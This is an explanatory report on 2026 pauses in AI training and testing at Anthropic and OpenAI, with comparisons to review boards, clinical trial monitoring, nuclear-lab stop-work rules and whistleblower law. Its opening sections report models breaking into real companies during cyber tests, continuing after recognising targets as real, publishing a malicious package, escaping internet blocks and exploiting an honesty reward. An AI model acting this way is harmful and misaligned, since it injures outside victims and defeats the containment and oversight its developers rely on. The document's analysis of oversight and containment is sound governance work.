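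Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had broken into three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

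- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
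- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest break-ins dated from April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

Anthropic then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules on which it trains models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions for restarting. For internal cyber tests, the company built an automated detector that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers had to commit to using a sealed environment with no internet access by default, checking that it was sealed before each evaluation, telling the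 model exactly what was off limits and monitoring runs live.

By 31 August, internal and external cyber tests had resumed, along with most of the training. Some environments still needed manual review or a better detector. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, judged Anthropic's training pause smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause.

Anthropic's conditions are easier to verify than OpenAI's, because an inspector could check whether a test environment has internet access. But they mostly concern containment, and Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). In a later assessment, it conceded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity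 was present". So Anthropic had restarted the tests before it knew how much of the problem lay in the models. That may have been reasonable if the new containment was strong, because researchers need tests to study a misaligned model, but it left little protection if the containment failed again.

Anthropic had also interrupted training earlier in the year, before anyone knew of the break-ins. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist and exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and required those it repaired to pass a new review. These halts are good evidence that staff could stop work over a bad pattern of behaviour. But the process was not fully reliable, because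 human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

### A safety case before training

At the end of September OpenAI proposed a more orderly way to decide whether a training run may go ahead. The developer would document its reasons for thinking the run safe, ideally in a full safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to AI development, including training.

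According to thezvi's outline of the proposal, the document covers the model's alignment, the training tasks and their scoring, containment, monitoring, and the risk that remains after these safeguards. Staff write down dissenting views and imagine beforehand how the run could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then approve it. The developer must be able to pause the run or return the model to an earlier saved version, and must investigate and disclose incidents.

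Requiring three approvals suggests that a run should not start if any one of the three approvers refuses. It is unclear who would settle a disagreement, and OpenAI was still writing the framework for putting the proposal into practice. All three approvers are part of management. Thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that no single level of the company could approve a run alone.

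Suppose a team wants to train a new agent on one million coding tasks. Its safety case has to support the claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. In tests, the model tried to leave its environment in one task out of every 10,000, which implies about 100 attempts during the run. The team argues that its containment stops 99% of attempts and that monitors would catch the remaining one before it did damage. These figures are invented, but reviewers have to examine claims like these.

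The 99% figure is the weak point because it is only right if each attempt is a separate event. A model that finds one gap can use it again in later tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. If this run depended on a shared package server like the one OpenAI's agents exploited, one flaw might let most of the 100 attempts through. The head of safety should refuse approval until the team has removed the server or shown that the agents cannot use it to get out.

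Suppose the team makes the change, all three leaders approve the run, and on the sixth day an agent gets past the internet block and queries a public chatbot. No outsider is hurt, but the team's claim about containment was wrong, so staff should pause the run and find the gap. They should also check whether training has rewarded the behaviour and, if it has, go back to a saved version from before it appeared. The run should restart only after the three leaders have accepted a corrected case.

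Thezvi would go further and treat every attempt to break out as an incident, even if the containment held. In this example, staff would then have to investigate about 100 cases. That is a lot of work, but they would learn about the model's behaviour from the attempts before one succeeded.

### The announcements of 30 November

Two months later, Anthropic announced a pause in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including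 whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei said the delay had already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

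Under the second commitment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei had recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the inadequacy of the offer almost beyond words.

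A waiting period probably has little effect on the overall pace of AI progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a mathematical forecast to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about 37 days. Such forecasts depend on many uncertain assumptions, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

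A two-week wait could still give staff time to test the new model for bad behaviour before it wrote code for its successor. Two weeks seems short, given that Anthropic took about three months to discover its models' first break-ins.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their essay on common standards, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which society could relax as safety techniques improve. At the first capability threshold, the main test of a developer's safeguards would be whether people can still monitor the model. The essay suggests measuring capability using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), alongside other evaluations. OpenAI began publishing its own perplexity results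 but did not commit to a new pause.

### What the halts cost

Neither company appears to have published an estimate of the revenue its halts delayed. In August, OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has said that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

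Lost time probably matters more. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay would postpone about $1.4 billion in revenue. Most of that money would arrive later, unless customers moved to a competitor. The company would keep selling its existing models during the pause. A research pause is therefore much cheaper than withdrawing a product, at least if it is short and the company's models are still competitive when it ends.

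Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Its shares were up about 10% on the day Amodei's essay was in the news, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day and funds that track them had to buy the stock, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay.

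### Whether the companies can govern themselves

The companies present this record as a reason to trust them to act before the law requires it. Altman wrote on 14 September that the industry need not wait for legislation to start building confidence in its safety, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

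The halts support part of the claim. Managers stopped valuable work, sometimes within hours, and accepted delays of weeks in a close race. The objection that managers acted only after accidents is fair for OpenAI's pauses in July and September and for Anthropic's halt of its cyber tests, but not for GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's training freeze in April. Amodei says the six-week delay was not a response to any incident either.

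But the companies needed prompting to find some of their worst failures. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one. After an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's first restart also casts doubt on its judgement. The company resumed its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later another agent got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI has not said whether that agent came from the restarted run.

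Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date for Anthropic's training run and will not see when it starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. There is some independent reason to believe the delay is real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders cannot judge from the prospectus whether Anthropic used the time well.

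Other critics think pauses of this length are much too short, even if the companies carry them out honestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general stop as "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a legal ban on superintelligence, answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

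Management appears to have chosen all of these halts, which is their most serious weakness. None shows what would happen if the safety staff or the board wanted to keep a project closed and the chief executive wanted to reopen it. An outside check before each restart would make the decision less dependent on the chief executive. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, but nothing public suggests that METR can refuse a restart.

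## How medicine and hazardous industries divide the power to stop

Hospitals, drug companies and nuclear laboratories also have disputes over whether risky work should stop or restart, and American rules specify in advance who decides many of them. Depending on the rule, a board can withdraw permission for the work, a committee of experts can advise stopping, or any worker can stop a task immediately.

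### Review boards can withdraw permission

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that approves research on people before it starts and can stop it later. The federal regulation *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* (eCFR) says a board may suspend or terminate its approval if the researchers are not following its requirements or if the study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". The board does not have to prove that the study caused the harm. It must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency. Michigan State University's *Termination or Suspension of IRB Approval* cites a parallel rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.

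An institutional review board's (IRB's) decision to suspend or terminate approval is binding, because research that needs approval cannot continue without it. The institution's leaders cannot overrule the board. Marywood University's *Suspension or Termination* states that officials may not approve research that an IRB has not approved. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power because it only advises.

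A study can hurt somebody between board meetings, so institutions also let one person suspend it in an emergency. Boards at Johns Hopkins normally suspend studies at a convened meeting, but the *Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2025) lets a board chair or a designated official do so alone after certain events. Restarting a study can take longer. Under UTHealth Houston's *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), if the board suspended a study because of risk, it considers the request to reinstate the study at its next convened meeting and can approve the request, add restrictions or continue the suspension.

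The suspension rule itself contains no protection against retaliation. Board members decide as a group, which makes it harder to single one out, and outsiders learn their reasons through the report to the government. But many members work for the institution whose research they review, so they may still feel pressure to keep a valuable study open.

### Monitoring committees advise the sponsor

During a long clinical trial, somebody has to check whether the treatment is hurting patients. The people running the trial should usually not see the interim results, because the results could influence how they treat patients or report symptoms. Instead, a data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians, reviews the results and advises the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial).

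The FDA encourages sponsors to set up a data monitoring committee for trials that are large, long or risky, but requires one only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that members should be independent of the sponsor and have no other part in the trial. The FDA also warns against choosing people who already have strong opinions about the treatment. These expectations come from the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), non-binding guidance that was still in draft in July 2026.

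The Women's Health Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health sponsored, shows how a committee reaches its advice. One of its trials randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. An independent board reviewed the results every six months. The investigators reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 2002 that the board had a rule for stopping the trial, which set how strong the evidence of harm had to be at each review.

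The rule had to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a board tests for harm every six months and treats any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance as proof, it will probably raise a false alarm eventually. The trial therefore used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which require very strong evidence early on and less as data accumulate. It also required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The board consulted a "global index" that combined the main harms and benefits, so that one bad result would not automatically outweigh several good ones.

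At the review of 31 May 2002, the boundary for breast cancer was a z-score of −2.32. A z-score measures how far a result lies from no difference, in standard errors, and here a negative score meant that women on hormones were doing worse. The breast cancer score was −3.19, past the boundary. The global index, at −1.62, also pointed to overall harm. The board recommended stopping, and the women stopped taking the pills after an average of 5.2 years. Invasive breast cancer had developed in 166 of the 8,506 women on hormones and 124 of the 8,102 on placebo, or about eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women.

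In 2000 and 2001 the board had taken the milder step of having participants told that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased among women taking hormones. The trial continued because the overall balance of benefits and risks was still unclear.

Even a recommendation this well supported is only advice. National Law Review notes that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to terminate a trial, so the sponsor also decides whether to restart it, subject to the review board's approval. The members' main protection is their independence, since the sponsor does not otherwise employ them. The FDA also recommends that sponsors tell it about every safety-related recommendation, so a sponsor that follows this guidance cannot quietly ignore one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the company to tell a regulator when the chief executive rejects its advisory group's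 recommendation.

AI companies could also copy the sponsor and the board, who agreed what would count as too much harm before either knew the results. Under OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, that question isn't settled until a model is ready and a delay has become expensive.

### Any worker can stop a dangerous task

The US Department of Energy owns laboratories and nuclear sites that contractors run. Its rule for these contractors, in eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), gives workers two rights "without reprisal". They may decline a task if they reasonably believe it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to them and there is too little time to use the normal procedures. They may also stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger or another serious hazard. They must do so "in a justifiable and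 responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures.

SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) requires anyone told to stop work at the Stanford physics laboratory to do so immediately and safely, even if the hazard is only perceived. That person and whoever called the stop then discuss the problem. If they consider the danger imminent, a supervisor reports it, the area manager puts the equipment in a safe state, and the laboratory's director and the Department of Energy are notified.

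Restarting work after an imminent danger requires much more agreement. The supervisor must update the safety controls, and the department head and two safety officials must accept them. An associate laboratory director then authorises the restart, and the area manager releases the work. Anyone involved who thinks the decision is unjustified can appeal, but one of the two people who hear the appeal is the associate director who authorised the restart. Other laboratories require less agreement. Under Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program*, a division manager authorises the restart in writing and the chief operations officer settles disputes.

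Berkeley Lab separates formal stops from minor interruptions. Someone who is unsure about a task can interrupt it informally, ask a colleague and carry on without telling management. After a formal stop, the responsible division and the safety division must both agree to resume, any differences of professional opinion must be resolved, and everyone affected must hear how the problem was fixed.

Contractors that break the Energy Department's rule, including its ban on reprisals, can face a civil penalty of up to $121,876 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Workers who suffer retaliation can also file a complaint. Under eCFR's *Filing a complaint based on retaliation for refusal to participate*, however, a worker who refused a task can complain on that ground only if they first asked the employer to remove the danger, the employer refused, and they reported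 the matter to an official within 30 days. A worker who had no time to ask before refusing may therefore have to rely on a different ground, such as having disclosed a danger to the employer.

### How many people should have to agree?

A rule that lets one person halt work will stop safe work more often than a rule that requires several people to agree, but it will miss fewer dangers. Suppose five people watch the same research. If the work is safe, each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If it is dangerous, each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

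If a halt needs at least k of n people, its probability is:

P(halt) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n, and p is the chance that one person calls for a halt. For safe work p is 0.02, and P(halt) is the rate of false halts. For dangerous work p is 0.7, and the rate of misses is 1 − P(halt).

| People who must agree to halt | False halts when work is safe | Misses when work is dangerous |
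| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% | 0.3^5 = 0.24% |
| Any two | 0.38% | 3.1% |
| Any three | 0.008% | 16% |
| All five | 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion | 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% |

The figure for three people is the chance that fewer than three of the five notice the danger. It is the sum of the chances that nobody notices (0.3^5 = 0.2%), that one person does (5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 = 2.8%) and that two do (10 × 0.7^2 × 0.3^3 = 13.2%), or about 16%.

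Whether one person should be able to halt work or three should have to agree depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions, ten of which involve dangerous work. It should expect about 95 needless halts and almost no missed dangers if one person can halt work, compared with almost no needless halts but one or two missed dangers if three must agree. The one-person rule is better if missing a danger does more harm than about 59 needless halts. If each halt lasts two hours, 59 of them take about five days, which is far less harmful than a break-in at another company. If each halt closes a research programme for a year, the one-person rule is much harder to defend.

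The assumption of independence matters as much as the voting rule. Suppose all five people rely on one report, and in 10% of dangerous cases the report leaves out the danger. Then nobody sees it in those cases. Even if one person can halt the work, the miss rate rises from 0.24% to 10.2%:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^5 = 10.2%

Another hundred readers of the same report would not bring it below 10%. A report that wrongly describes safe work as dangerous could also persuade all five to stop it. A large committee therefore adds little if every member depends on the same summary. Giving one member of OpenAI's SSC the raw agent transcripts might help more than adding three directors.

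### One person to pause, several to restart

These figures support letting one person order a short pause, while a wider group decides whether to restart or terminate the work. A needless short pause does little harm, so a company can tolerate many of them. Termination may disperse a team and waste years of work, so a company has good reason to require wider agreement. Energy Department laboratories already come close to this arrangement, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives its staff a similar power to pause.

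But the wider group can easily undo the benefit. Suppose one of the first five people pauses the work, and a second group of five with the same error rates can restart it by majority vote. The second group would wrongly restart about 16% of dangerous projects, so the arrangement would miss about as many dangers as a majority vote at the start. To preserve the benefit, the pause has to give the second group better information. If an investigation cut each member's chance of missing the danger from 30% to 10%, a majority would wrongly restart fewer than 1% of dangerous projects.

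A company also has to decide what happens when the pause expires. Suppose four of the group's five members must agree to act, and each still misses 30% of dangers. If work resumes unless four vote to extend the pause, 47% of dangerous projects restart. If work stays closed until four vote to restart it, only 3% do, though 0.4% of safe projects also remain closed by mistake. Keeping the work closed seems the better default for serious alarms, with a deadline by which the group must meet so that a project does not end merely because nobody acted.

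One objection is that staff would interrupt research constantly, which could happen at a large company. If 200 people could each halt a safe run, and each had a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, at least one would stop it 98% of the time. The power should therefore go to people who can see the work and have been trained to judge it. A nuclear laboratory can give the power to everyone partly because most workers see only the tasks around them. Berkeley Lab's informal interruptions also let people settle small doubts without a formal review.

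Competition is a more serious problem for restarting a run than for pausing it. A company is unlikely to fall behind its rivals because an engineer stopped a run for an afternoon, but it could miss a launch if a committee takes three weeks to meet. A deadline for review would limit the delay but would not remove the pressure on the people deciding. The women's trial is only modest evidence that a sponsor will resist such pressure, because its sponsor was a government agency with no drug to sell.

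The Energy Department's rules are under similar pressure. After President Trump ordered faster approval of new reactors, the department's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) proposed looser safety requirements for some contractors, although the changes it listed did not include the stop-work right. In August 2026 the department revised 46 directives for its laboratories and other sites. A letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate, partly because the revision removed formal ways of resolving disputes. A right to stop work may survive such changes but become weaker if nobody independent settles disputes over restarting.

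A third objection is that staff could use the power in internal disputes, for example by halting a rival team's project just before a deadline. It seems reasonable to require a written reason and to allow halts only for safety. The contract for another federal laboratory, Brookhaven National Laboratory, has a similar limit. Under its *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority*, any Energy Department employee can stop work that causes substantial harm or imminent danger, but only the contracting officer can stop it for other reasons. A company could also require new evidence before anyone renews a pause.

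Punishing people for false alarms is riskier, because in the example above even careful staff are wrong 2% of the time. An employee who sees colleagues lose bonuses over reasonable mistakes will probably wait until they are certain before stopping work. The Energy Department judges a worker's refusal to do a task by whether their belief in the hazard was reasonable. This protects someone who misjudged a hazard but still allows discipline for someone who invented one. It is hard to establish how often workers abuse the power to stop work, because the laboratories' published procedures contain no counts and SLAC requires departments to keep completed stop-work forms for only 90 days.

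### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

A laboratory worker can often see a leaking pipe or an exposed wire, but an AI researcher may have to find the danger in thousands of pages of agent transcripts, and may disagree with colleagues about what it means. The miss rate could be far higher than 30% for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

AI companies cannot easily copy the women's trial either, because it compared two large groups on outcomes that doctors knew how to count. When one agent escapes from a test, there may be no control group and no agreed way to turn the event into a z-score. Companies could still set boundaries for things they can count, such as attempts to leave the test environment per 10,000 tasks. But finding no such attempts in testing would be weak evidence of safety if the model behaved differently elsewhere.

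AI research can also put different people at risk. Review boards protect research subjects, who have normally consented, and the Energy Department's stop-work right mainly concerns danger to workers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victims were outsiders who had not consented and did not know about the test. A stop-work rule for AI research would have to cover harm to the public explicitly. Berkeley Lab's policy already covers significant environmental damage and substantial harm to public safety.

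The largest difference between these fields and AI is legal. A university cannot overrule its review board, and an Energy Department contractor that punishes a worker for stopping work can be fined. An AI company can write both protections into its safety policy, but it can usually change that policy later. California, New York and Illinois do not appear to give AI workers a legal right to halt a training run. An engineer fired for stopping one would have to look to whistleblower rules for protection.

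## Whistleblowing when internal channels fail

An engineer who loses their job for stopping a training run, or for telling outsiders about one, will usually have to rely on whistleblower law. Legislators wrote most of that law for people who report crimes and fraud. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the statute does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. It also does not cover dangers that break no law, and few laws govern how a company runs experiments on its own computers.

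The evidence of a hazard is usually in test results, agent transcripts or design documents, which employees have promised to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who discloses a lawful but reckless experiment could therefore be sued as well as dismissed.

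The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, may also protect staff of listed companies who disclose securities fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee of a listed AI company might therefore qualify if they believed it had misled investors about its safety controls, but would not if they thought it had described weak controls honestly.

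### The 2024 agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard papers for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company even if they disclosed nothing confidential. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned that April and refused to sign. He was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

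After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Sam Altman, who said the terms had been unknown to him, described himself as "genuinely embarrassed", and OpenAI promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. But the clause could silence employees even if OpenAI never enforced it, because they had no way of knowing that it wouldn't.

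In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to give up agreements that barred criticism of them over risks, and to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after those routes failed. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised them without charge, argued that AI employees needed to be able to discuss risks as well as illegal acts.

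OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) argued that voluntary commitments like those the letter sought would be unenforceable without a law behind them. A company could also withdraw such a commitment, as Anthropic later did with its pledge to pause.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 extended whistleblower protection to some dangers that break no law. Under the Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

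- the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

The employee must take the information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety organisations are not on the list. Developers may not use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent a report to anyone on the list.

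Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition quite narrow. LawAI thinks it could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. On the narrower reading, a researcher who saw an agent misbehave in a training run they had designed might have no protection, while a colleague on the safety team who heard about it second-hand would.

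Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53. A large developer breaches SB 53 if it ignores its published safety framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report an incident. An employee who knows that the company has falsely described its safeguards can therefore report this, even if the underlying experiment was lawful.

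Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

An anonymous report could have changed what OpenAI's directors knew before July 2026. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. If they had used the anonymous channel and their concern had qualified, the company would have had to share it with the directors within three months. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would also have received it. A director who then did nothing would find it harder to deny having seen a red flag.

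An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that somebody could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished them.

The law favours the employee in court. The employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy before trial and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

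LawAI puts the state's penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the main deterrent is the risk that the employee will sue.

### European and federal rules

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. LawAI considers SB 53's omission of relatives a particular problem in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

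The AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel through which people who work with a model provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies with at least 50 workers must also have an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is slower than California's monthly updates. The directive does not require them to inform the board.

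The European rules are less suited to dangers that break no law. A report must concern a breach of EU law, although the directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording. The AI Act largely excludes research on a model before it reaches the market. Providers that sign the safety chapter of the Commission's code of practice partly fill this gap by promising not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

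U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would cover such dangers directly. It defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

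An employee who won a case under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation for other losses. They would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Employers could not use contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. This would address the restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements that *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives as a reason for the bill.

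As of May 2026, the latest action listed in Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was the bill's introduction a year earlier, and the bill does not appear to have passed since.

A different federal proposal could weaken existing protection. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. If Congress removed those duties, a Californian employee could no longer claim protection for reporting a breach of them. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

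### A hazardous test that breaks no rule

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her company will put an unreleased model through a hacking test with no live monitoring. The test's network restrictions resemble some that agents have escaped before. No law forbids the test, and the company's published framework does not require monitoring for it. Her manager tells her the test will go ahead, so she considers reporting it to a public authority.

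Whether the law protects her depends largely on how much harm she expects. The table compares a test that might let agents do $20 million of damage to other companies with one that might let them disable hospital systems and kill 100 patients.

| Law | $20 million of damage | 100 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's general law | No protection, because she can point to no breach of law | No protection, for the same reason |
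| SB 53 | No protection, because the damage is below $1 billion | Protection if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief |
| New York's general law, if she worked there | Probably none, because the danger is to property | Protection if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive, if she worked in the EU | Only if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law | The same, though a breach is easier to argue |
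| Federal bill, if Congress passed it | Uncertain, because she would have to show a danger to public safety or national security | Protection |

New York's ordinary whistleblower law would sometimes protect the engineer better than California's special one, SB 53. LawAI notes that the New York law covers a significant danger to even one person, while SB 53 requires a danger to more than 50 people. If she expected the hospital attack to kill 40 patients and injure nobody else, she would have a good claim in New York but not under SB 53.

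The high threshold also makes her guess at a number that nobody can calculate with confidence. She would not have to be right, because a court would ask whether her belief was reasonable. But she must decide whether to report without knowing how a judge would view her estimate, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

Even a protected report may not stop a dangerous test. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee's best chance of stopping the test may be to persuade a director or the on-call security team. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to someone in the company who has authority over them.

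### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped promote "pacing" AI development so that safety research could keep up.

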